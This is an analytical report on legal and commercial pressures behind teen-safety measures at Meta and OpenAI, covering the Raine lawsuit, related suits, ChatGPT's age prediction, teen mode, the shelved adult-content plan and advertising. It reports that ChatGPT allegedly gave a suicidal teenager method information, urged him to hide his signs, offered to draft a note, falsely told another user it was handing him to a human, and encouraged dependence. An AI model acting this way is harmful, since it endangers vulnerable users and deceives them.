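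The pause is harder to explain as a reaction to the press, since it came five months after Reuters' report and covered characters that were supposed to discuss only harmless subjects. The approaching trials fit the timing better. One in Los Angeles was due the week after the announcement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), and New Mexico's began ten days after the announcement. YPulse, a firm that studies young consumers, argued in *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026) that the timing "isn't coincidental". Meta's lawyers clearly saw the chatbots as a problem in New Mexico, because they had tried to keep testimony about them out of the trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

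Meta also had a legal reason to act before the trial. In a nuisance case, a New Mexico court can order changes only to stop continuing harm or prevent harm that is highly probable. A company that has already withdrawn a product from teenagers can argue that there is nothing left to stop. That argument might not have worked, since a company can reverse a voluntary pause, and Biedscheid later restricted the chatbots.

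Still, the trial can't fully explain the pause. Meta applied the pause worldwide, although a New Mexico judge could protect only minors in New Mexico, and kept it in place after the jury's verdict in March. Meta said it wanted to apply the parental controls to a new version of the characters. That explains why it delayed the controls, but not why it closed the old characters in the meantime instead of leaving them open, as it had since October.

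A trial can also bring bad press, because lawyers can read internal messages aloud in court and reporters can publish them the same day. Meta had handed over the messages itself, so it knew what the public might soon learn. When Reuters covered the filing, it could add that Meta had removed teenagers' access the week before. Either the verdict or the headlines would have given Meta a reason to pause access in January, and the dates alone don't show which one led to the decision.

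### Can bad press teach a company something?

Several commentators credit reporters with the changes. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* said in its headline that the rules had stood until a journalist got hold of them and asked about them. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls* said Reuters' reporting had prompted Meta to overhaul its policies. But Julie Scelfo, who founded the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that only "adequate regulation and enforcement" stop such companies from maximising profit. The romance rule was still in place after April 2025, which supports her view that bad press often isn't enough. However, Meta made its August deletions in response to questions from Reuters, not from a regulator.

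The bad press also led Meta to change its policies on some subjects much more than others. The same document allowed racist arguments, and Stone said that Meta had left other criticised passages unrevised. Reuters had also reported on a cognitively impaired man who died after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a fake address. Yet the restrictions that followed were for teenagers. If Meta had acted only out of embarrassment, it would probably have announced something comparable for vulnerable adults. Either Meta thought harm to children was worse, or it knew that senators, juries and parents would think so. Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center worried in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that policymakers would overemphasise age gates and forget that lonely adults are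 vulnerable too.

A company may act after a bad press report because its leaders learned something new from it, not only to protect its image. Leaders of a large company can't read every chat or every page of its training rules, and a reporter who tests a chatbot may find a fault that they missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called leaked rules like Meta's some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave. If so, executives who had never read the rules may also learn from them.

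This defence is more convincing for the chatbots' behaviour than for the rules. Meta may well have learned from outside tests how its chatbots answered teenagers who talked about self-harm. But it didn't need Reuters to discover a rule that its own staff had written and approved, and Clegg had warned about teenagers' sexual use of the companions before leaving in early 2025. At most, Reuters alerted executives who had not read the rule. Meta declined to publish the corrected rules. Publishing them would have let outsiders look for other mistakes, but would have embarrassed Meta further if they found any.

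## The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's legal exposure

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for homework. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and on 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. ChatGPT is a general assistant, whereas families sued Character.AI over a product built for companionship, and the reports about Meta also concerned chatbots that played characters.

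When Adam died, OpenAI's terms already required teenagers to have a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, but the company did not check whether a parent had agreed. Both sides can use that rule in court.

### What the Raines allege

According to the family's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork in subjects such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and loss, and in December about suicide. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide the signs when he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, and offered to draft a suicide note. They learned of the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

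Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's systems had recorded. The company's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, which was 16. OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

The same software gave a risk score of zero to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations. OpenAI could argue that this score shows the software was too unreliable to cut people off automatically. The Raines use it to argue that the company ignored months of earlier warnings.

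### Seven claims

The Raines make seven claims, which overlap a good deal.

| Claim | What the Raines argue |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the risks of its design outweighed the benefits |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI knew, or could have known, that users might become dependent, and did not tell them |
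| Negligent design | A careful company would have tested for longer, stopped conversations about suicide, and included age verification and parental controls |
| Negligent failure to warn | A careful company would have told parents about the risks and how to monitor their children's use |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI broke California laws on encouraging suicide and on unlicensed psychotherapy, and misled customers about safety |
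| Wrongful death | The parents lost their son's company and support |
| Survival action | The parents can bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived |

The Raines call three parts of ChatGPT's design defective. They say OpenAI gave conflicting instructions by telling ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. They also say that ChatGPT had no automatic stop for conversations about suicide, and that several features encouraged dependence, including a memory that was on by default, human-sounding sympathy, flattery and constant offers to keep talking.

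A chatbot can have any of these features without being sold as a friend, so the makers of general assistants can also face liability for them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that courts have begun to consider whether a particular feature works like a safety mechanism or some other part of an ordinary product. Under this approach, a plaintiff can challenge ChatGPT's memory without first proving that all software is a product. The guide adds that even defendants who eventually win may have to hand over records of their design decisions and internal tests.

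The Raines cite ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The comparison is effective but imperfect, because a request for the text of a book is easy to recognise, whereas a teenager may mention death in an essay, a joke or a cry for help. Ending the chat could also leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to, so the best design might continue the conversation, refuse to give information about suicide methods and bring in a human.

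The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to one week so it could launch a day before a Google event. In results OpenAI later published, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single messages, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines treat this as an admission. They also allege that OpenAI had removed rules requiring ChatGPT to refuse to talk about suicide. Such a change could be reasonable, since a flat refusal turns away people who want help, but OpenAI would have to show that this was its reason.

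### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

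The complaint itself supports the point about Adam's history, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law, the Raines have to show only that the defects were a substantial factor in his death, and a product can be one even when the person was already vulnerable. The 100 referrals are hard to judge without the transcripts. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so it could have recommended help often and still done harm in other messages.

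OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules. It attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in PC Gamer). It cited terms that bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Claims Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

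### How an age rule can help a defendant

Manufacturers are liable for harm from intended and reasonably foreseeable uses of a product. If OpenAI forbids unsupervised use by minors, it can argue that it neither intended nor should have expected such use. A judge or jury who fully accepted that argument would reject the product claims.

A partial win would also help the company, because California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault. The words "in whole or in part" leave room for such a reduction. If a jury set damages at $10 million and assigned a fifth of the fault to the user for breaking the rules, the company would pay $8 million.

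Under the consent rule, OpenAI can also argue that parents who agreed to their child's use of ChatGPT took on the job of supervising it. If the parents didn't agree, OpenAI can argue that the child had no permission to use ChatGPT.

These arguments are weaker against a teenager than against an adult. A minor can usually void the terms of service, and courts judge a child's carelessness by what they expect of a child that age. OpenAI also relied on children to obtain their parents' consent. Parents who never hear about that rule are unlikely to supervise their children because of it, and it doesn't warn them of the danger.

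### How the same rule can hurt one

A company that requires parental consent must expect some minors to use its chatbot, and presumably thinks they need an adult's supervision. If it makes no effort to obtain that consent, a plaintiff can present the rule as proof that the company foresaw the danger and did nothing.

The rule helps the Raines mainly as evidence that OpenAI considered an adult's involvement necessary. They hardly need it to show that OpenAI expected teenagers to use ChatGPT, because so many do. They also quote Altman as saying that teenagers used it "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

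If OpenAI had contacted a parent, explained the risks and received approval, it could more credibly say that the family shared responsibility. If a teenager had used someone else's identity document to get past a serious age check, OpenAI could much more easily describe them as an unauthorised user. Fear of liability therefore gives a company a good reason to enforce its rules with real checks.

It is less clear that an age check alone would have saved Adam, because ChatGPT had already stored his age and OpenAI allowed 16-year-olds to use it with consent. ChatGPT did not respond differently to a user known to be 16, for example by alerting his parents. A rule like Anthropic's could have kept him out altogether if OpenAI had acted on the age ChatGPT had stored.

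### The coordinated cases

Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could take over, barring new motions about discovery or whether the claims were legally valid.

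OpenAI supported this arrangement and the Raines opposed it. The order doesn't include the Raines' reasons, but they had filed months before the other plaintiffs and probably had the most to lose from waiting. The pause also delayed any dispute over OpenAI's internal documents, which could show whether the company was planning parental controls before the family sued.

The lawyers who requested coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a product, or that free-speech law protects its answers, could affect all of them. In mid-October 2026, lawyers still expected new cases to join. The Raines' case appears to have had no trial date or settlement by then, and no jury has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

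### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many of the same passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app as part of this false reassurance, treating the ratings as a promise to parents that OpenAI allegedly broke.

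They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without getting proper consent or doing enough to find out which users were children. A mother had filed a proposed class action about children's data the day before.

Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day as the states. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), who also represent the Raines, say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical discussions that convinced him that life was suffering.

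If that account is accurate, OpenAI could not easily respond as it did to the Raines, because it would have no earlier illness to point to. Philosophical pessimism is also an ordinary subject for a bright teenager, so a filter for self-harm requests might find nothing to block. But the same facts make causation harder to prove, because the family has to show that ideas a 15-year-old could have found in a library led to his death. His father, Charbel Habib, asks, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" That question goes beyond whether the safeguards failed, and a teen version with better filters would not resolve it.

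### Florida's action against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of deceptive trade practices, negligence and violations of product liability law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying parents and getting their consent.

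Executives are usually liable for harm their company causes only if they took part in it themselves. The Raines therefore allege that Altman personally moved up GPT-4o's launch and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. Florida likewise alleges that he ignored warnings for commercial gain, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). If either claim succeeds, executives deciding how strictly to check ages would risk their own money as well as the company's.

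Florida alleges in its complaint that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" (quoted in Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). The verification claim may be fair if it means that most users never have to show evidence of their age, but "no gatekeeping" is hard to reconcile with the age prediction OpenAI had started introducing in January. OpenAI replied that "minors need significant protection", in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

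Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the same claims are now before state courts in Florida and eight other states. A ruling for OpenAI in California would not bind those courts.

### What the dates show

OpenAI announced most of its protections for teenagers close to a filing or a hearing.

| Date | Legal or political event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 45 attorneys general warn 12 companies about harm to children | |
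| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Says it plans parental controls |
| 16 September 2025 | Matthew Raine and other parents testify in the Senate | Says it is building age prediction |
| Late September 2025 | | Launches parental controls |
| January 2026 | Court holds its hearing on coordinating the cases | Starts rolling out age prediction |
| February–March 2026 | Court coordinates 12 cases | Announces a "trusted contact" feature for adults |
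| June–August 2026 | Florida sues | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |

The most striking match in timing is on 26 August, when the Raines filed their lawsuit and OpenAI announced parental controls. OpenAI can't have designed the controls in the hours after the filing. It may have prepared the announcement because it knew the lawsuit was coming, or brought forward work already under way. The attorneys general had also written to OpenAI the day before, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, and Altman had spoken publicly in July about young people's overreliance on ChatGPT.

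OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and let teenagers use it for nearly three years without parental controls, then released the controls about a month after the Raines sued in August. This suggests that the difficulty of building them was not the main reason for the delay, and that legal and political pressure at least made them a higher priority. The dates in January are much weaker evidence, since OpenAI had announced age prediction four months earlier and a hearing on how to manage lawsuits gave it no special reason to act that week.

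The content of OpenAI's changes is also consistent with fear of liability. The Raines asked the court to order mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls, and a system that notifies parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI later introduced a milder version of each: age prediction, optional parental controls, and alerts for parents who link their accounts. The Raines had also asked for quarterly audits by an independent monitor, which would have taken some decisions away from OpenAI.

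California's own evidence rule, which applies in its state courts instead of the federal one, stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof of fault. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not cover strict product liability. The Raines may therefore be able to cite the parental controls as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was feasible all along. OpenAI introduced the controls anyway, perhaps because it was more worried about future deaths and lawsuits than about strengthening the Raines' case.

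### Plaintiffs whom no age gate would have protected

Most of the early cases concern adults. Only two of the eight cases in the request for coordination involved minors. The five people whose families were suing over their deaths were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A later suit, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), involves a 53-year-old user. Even Uthmeier, while accusing OpenAI of endangering children, highlighted the death of Joshua Enneking, who was 26.

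The adults' claims also resemble the Raines'. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist, validated his suicidal thoughts and falsely told him it was handing him over to a human. Shamblin was 23, so restrictions on minors would not have applied to him even with perfect age detection.

If OpenAI were responding only to the lawsuits it faced, we would therefore expect most of its changes to cover all users. Some do, including a feature announced in March 2026 that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support (Pinkston, 2026). Liability explains this feature better than it explains age prediction, because the feature addresses the larger group of plaintiffs. OpenAI discussed its safeguards and the coordinated lawsuits in the same update, although it introduced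 the legal news with the word "Separately".

Cases about minors may still worry a company out of proportion to their number. Jurors are likely to be more sympathetic to a dead 16-year-old, the terms of service offer less protection, and attorneys general tend to organise around children. An age limit also costs less than changing the whole product, which might drive away paying adults. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has reasons to start with minors, though they aren't the only people at risk.

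### What a company owes once it knows a user's age

Finding out who is a minor can increase a company's legal duties. COPPA's parental consent requirement, for example, depends on actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Florida alleges that OpenAI has that knowledge and, according to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, cites the lack of age verification on the free version. This is a strange argument by itself, because a company that doesn't check users' ages will usually know less about them. Florida would have a stronger argument if it cited chats in which children gave their age.

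A rule that depends on actual knowledge gives a company a reason not to look. Under negligence law, what the company should have known also matters. In another case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The more closely a company monitors its users, the harder it is to argue that it could not have known.

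Age prediction also creates records that a plaintiff can demand. If OpenAI's model had estimated a 40% chance that a user was a minor, the company had treated the user as an adult, and the user had died, the family's lawyer would ask why 40% was not enough to treat the user as a minor. A lower threshold would have protected that teenager but restricted more adults, and a jury would see only the harm to the teenager.

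Parental alerts carry a similar risk. A company that offers to protect someone can become liable if it does so carelessly and people rely on it. A mother who believes ChatGPT will warn her may check her son's phone less often. In *Fake Friend*'s October test, two of the four parent accounts received no warning. If that happened to her, her family would have a claim that did not exist before OpenAI offered alerts.

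OpenAI could have avoided some of these new duties by barring teenagers, as Anthropic does. It would still have had to look for minors who lied about their age, but it would not have made promises to their parents. OpenAI kept serving teenagers and accepted more responsibility for them, so it probably thought the benefit of serving them, or of telling them apart from adults, outweighed the extra legal risk.

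## ChatGPT's age prediction and the business case for separating teenagers from adults

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate the ages of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI uses the estimates to help decide which accounts get the teen version and which can be shown advertisements. For several months, it also planned to rely on them to keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations.

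### How the model estimates age

In January, OpenAI listed four signals its model uses: how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the owner's stated age. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Most of these signals are weak by themselves. Someone who doesn't use ChatGPT during school hours and asks about algebra in the evening could be a pupil or a teacher. The age of an account can be more informative, since a 13-year-old with an account dating from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would have opened it at about age nine. OpenAI hasn't explained how the model weighs the signals against each other.

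The model's estimate can override a user's stated birthdate. An adult whose account moves to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, the company that also runs Anthropic's identity checks. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account.

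When OpenAI launched age prediction, it promised that anyone wrongly placed in the teen version would "always" have a fast way to correct the mistake. It now guarantees this only to adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version. Other users have to check whether their account offers the option.

OpenAI also promised to default to the safer version whenever it wasn't confident of someone's age or had incomplete information. Taken literally, this would put every new account in the teen version, because new accounts have no history to analyse. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered accounts stayed in the adult version even after testers said they were 13. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers had also hinted at their age in about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations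 and middle-school homework.

OpenAI's reply to Fried about its two-week prediction period suggests that ChatGPT applies an intermediate set of protections, instead of the full teen version, when a user's age is uncertain. The reply does not establish whether the model would have flagged the accounts in the second week.

The model has even less information about people who don't log in. Koh notes that a ChatGPT account is optional, so a teenager can avoid both the birthdate question and the analysis of their account history.

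### What changes in ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The product is not a separate app or model. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI expected to reach all such accounts within two weeks of the launch on 18 August 2026.

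The content limits cover graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since tightened its limits on weapons, and that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about them from teenagers even if nothing suggests violent intent.

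Other rules concern how ChatGPT presents itself. It should avoid romantic language and any suggestion of feelings, and it should not claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it shouldn't call itself a friend either. According to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, said staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers more often to take breaks.

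Banning particular words is easier than preventing dependence. When one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This reply encourages a worried teenager to carry on, even though it contains no romantic language or claim to have feelings. Teenagers can also make ChatGPT's tone friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, which the Institute thought might work against the rules on emotional dependence.

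For schoolwork, OpenAI offers Study Mode, which gives hints, questions and checks of understanding instead of finished answers. ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode if a student seems to want a shortcut on an assignment. A parent or teenager can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. These features are for home use, and OpenAI's product for schools is ChatGPT for Teachers.

Students can easily get around these study features. ChatGPT offered the Institute's testers a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during Study Hours set by a parent, and the testers could leave Study Mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. OpenAI told Fried that it had made leaving easy on purpose, after consulting education experts and teenagers. Good teachers might well agree with that choice. The choice also suits OpenAI commercially, since a student who can get a quick answer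 from ChatGPT has less reason to try a competitor.

Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, control features such as memory, and receive alerts about signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. Parent and child must both agree to the link. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the teen version should be safe even without parental controls. That is the right aim because most families never set up such controls, as the Institute points out.

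The default protections have not clearly improved ChatGPT's behaviour in a crisis. When the Institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI's data shows an increase in hotline resources, which could still be right if ChatGPT shows them in more conversations overall but in fewer of the kind the reviewers selected.

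### Reported error rates

OpenAI admits that age prediction is "not perfect", but its pages explaining the system give no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT every week, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

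The *Financial Times* reported a rate of about 10% later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) took this to mean that the system could misclassify one in ten users of any age, a different measure from the *Journal*'s. If both figures were right and a tenth of users were minors, the system would also have to misclassify nearly 10% of adults as minors. It is perhaps more likely that the two newspapers learned of similar estimates of the same error.

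Neither report gives a separate error rate for adults. Soon after the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in the teen version and saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. Such complaints show that some adults are misclassified, but not how often this happens.

### A worked example with 100 million accounts

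Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Suppose also that the company identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are not estimates of OpenAI's performance.

The company then places 9 million of the 10 million minors in the teen version and leaves 1 million in the adult one. It also places 5% of the 90 million adults, or 4.5 million people, in the teen version. The teen version therefore has 13.5 million users, a third of whom are adults. The share of adults is this high because adults greatly outnumber minors, as in the earlier example about Claude.

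A model of this kind typically estimates the probability that each account belongs to a minor, and the company applies the restrictions to accounts above a threshold it chooses. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other two rows use assumed rates for a stricter and a looser standard of evidence.

| When the company flags an account | Minors identified | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors left in the adult version | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of the teen version |
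|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 75% | 1% | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| On moderate evidence | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Even on weak evidence | 97% | 15% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from strong to moderate evidence protects another 1.5 million minors and restricts another 3.6 million adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. Lowering it again to weak evidence protects only 700,000 more minors but restricts another 9 million adults, or about 13 for each minor. The ratio rises because the minors who are easiest to recognise are identified first, and those who remain are increasingly hard to distinguish from adults.

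Whether it is fair to restrict 13 adults in order to protect one minor depends on what each of them loses. An adult who can correct the mistake with a selfie loses a few minutes, while a suicidal 14-year-old who is missed may lose an important protection, which is a reason for a low threshold. But some adults don't want to show their face to a company they have never heard of, and they will stay restricted. Missing a minor is also more serious when the adult version contains explicit material, so a company that adds it ought to lower the threshold and accept more mistakes about adults.

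A company can also report a high overall detection rate even if its model is weak. Suppose that 8 million of the 10 million minors gave their real age when they signed up. If the model found only 1 million of the other 2 million, the company could truthfully report that it had identified 90% of minors, despite missing half of those who had lied. It isn't clear whether the *Journal*'s 12% counted teenagers who had stated their real age. If it did, the model was worse at finding those who had lied than the figure suggests.

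ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. At the same rates, it would have about ten times as many misplaced users as in the table, with 10 million minors in the adult version and 45 million adults in the teen version.

### The plan for adult content

From the start, OpenAI linked age prediction to greater freedom for adults. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it said adults would have ways to prove their age "to unlock adult capabilities". In October 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations. He promised to allow such conversations for adults in December, and presented this as part of the principle of treating adult users like adults.

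The promise surprised many of OpenAI's staff and executives, according to the *Journal*'s reporting, summarised by Futurism. Outside the company, the investor Mark Cuban said the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the age filters (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI answered such doubts by pointing to the age-prediction system it was building.

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December and postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In January, the same month it began introducing age prediction, it briefed its wellbeing advisory council on the plan. The members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT,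 warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The concern about dependence applied even though the planned feature would have produced only text.

In early March, OpenAI said it was delaying the feature to focus on other products, according to Sherwood News. Later that month it confirmed to the *Financial Times* that the feature was on hold with no release date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

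The Next Web gives other reasons for the retreat besides the unreliable age checks. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what the project had to do with the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

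Errors in age prediction alone need not have stopped the plan. OpenAI could have required a document or selfie from everyone who wanted explicit conversations, instead of assuming that anyone the model didn't flag was an adult. Some minors would still have gained access with a relative's document, but probably far fewer than 12%. The advisers' objection about emotional dependence would have remained, since it also applied to verified adults.

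OpenAI evidently had reasons to separate teenagers from adults besides its plan to offer adult content, though that plan may have made it hurry. Some commentators treated age prediction as preparation for adult content, and the timing in the autumn of 2025 supports that view. But OpenAI kept age prediction after shelving the adult feature and, five months later, used it to place users in ChatGPT for Teens. The investors' view of the likely profit also makes it doubtful that erotica could have justified the whole system.

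### Advertising and future customers

Advertising is a more lasting commercial reason to separate teenagers from adults. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, less than three weeks after it started introducing age prediction. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI shows them only to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, and not to anyone who says they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be a minor. By August, it had also launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

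OpenAI makes the same promise to advertisers in *Ads in ChatGPT*. The promise is useful to advertisers because a bank, for example, gains little from showing a credit card ad to a 14-year-old and may face questions from reporters if it does. Separating teenagers from adults therefore helps OpenAI sell advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI can also present keeping ads away from teenagers as a way of protecting them.

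The rule costs OpenAI whatever it could earn by advertising to teenagers, as well as the advertising revenue from every adult it mistakes for a minor. If each adult in the example above would have brought in $10 a year from advertising, the 4.5 million wrongly flagged adults would cost the company $45 million a year, and flagging accounts on weak evidence would raise that to $135 million. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to set a high threshold, although it promises to choose the safer version when in doubt. Without knowing its threshold or error rates, outsiders can't tell whether revenue or caution has more influence.

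Adults who don't mind the teen restrictions also have a small reason not to correct the mistake, because it lets them use ChatGPT without advertisements.

About a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users are teenagers, and they will soon be adults. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep them even if those on the free plan bring in little now. A company that cared only about this year's revenue might exclude them, as Anthropic does. *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a transition that OpenAI is gradually introducing. About a week before it removes the teen protections, OpenAI notifies the user and any linked parent. The protections then turn off by default, the parent's control ends, and the user gets the adult features in the same account. The account can presumably also start showing advertisements.

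Any service with a separate version for minors needs a way to move them to the adult version at 18, so the transition is weak evidence of a plan to recruit customers early. But it shows how a teen version keeps users who would go elsewhere if they were banned. Someone who starts using ChatGPT for homework at 13 turns 18 with five years of habits and an account that still works. OpenAI hasn't published how many teenage users later subscribe, so the value of keeping them is still an inference from the company's incentives.

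The transition also depends on OpenAI getting the user's age right. If the company is about to treat a 16-year-old as an adult, a linked parent may receive the warning but can't verify the child's age. Only the teenager can do that, and a teenager who wants the adult version has an incentive not to.

The title of *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (J, 2025), by a consultant who advises companies on youth safety, suggests how protection and profit can go together. A company that wants to keep serving teenagers has to persuade parents and legislators that it can do so safely. Some protections, such as break reminders and the ban on ChatGPT acting as a friend, may reduce how much teenagers use it, but they would still make commercial sense if the alternative were a legal ban or another series of lawsuits.

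### Safety, privacy and freedom

Altman defended the system before OpenAI had built it. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) argues that OpenAI's principles conflict. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a doctor or lawyer, so their conversations deserve similar protection. Adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they want within broad limits. But for teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

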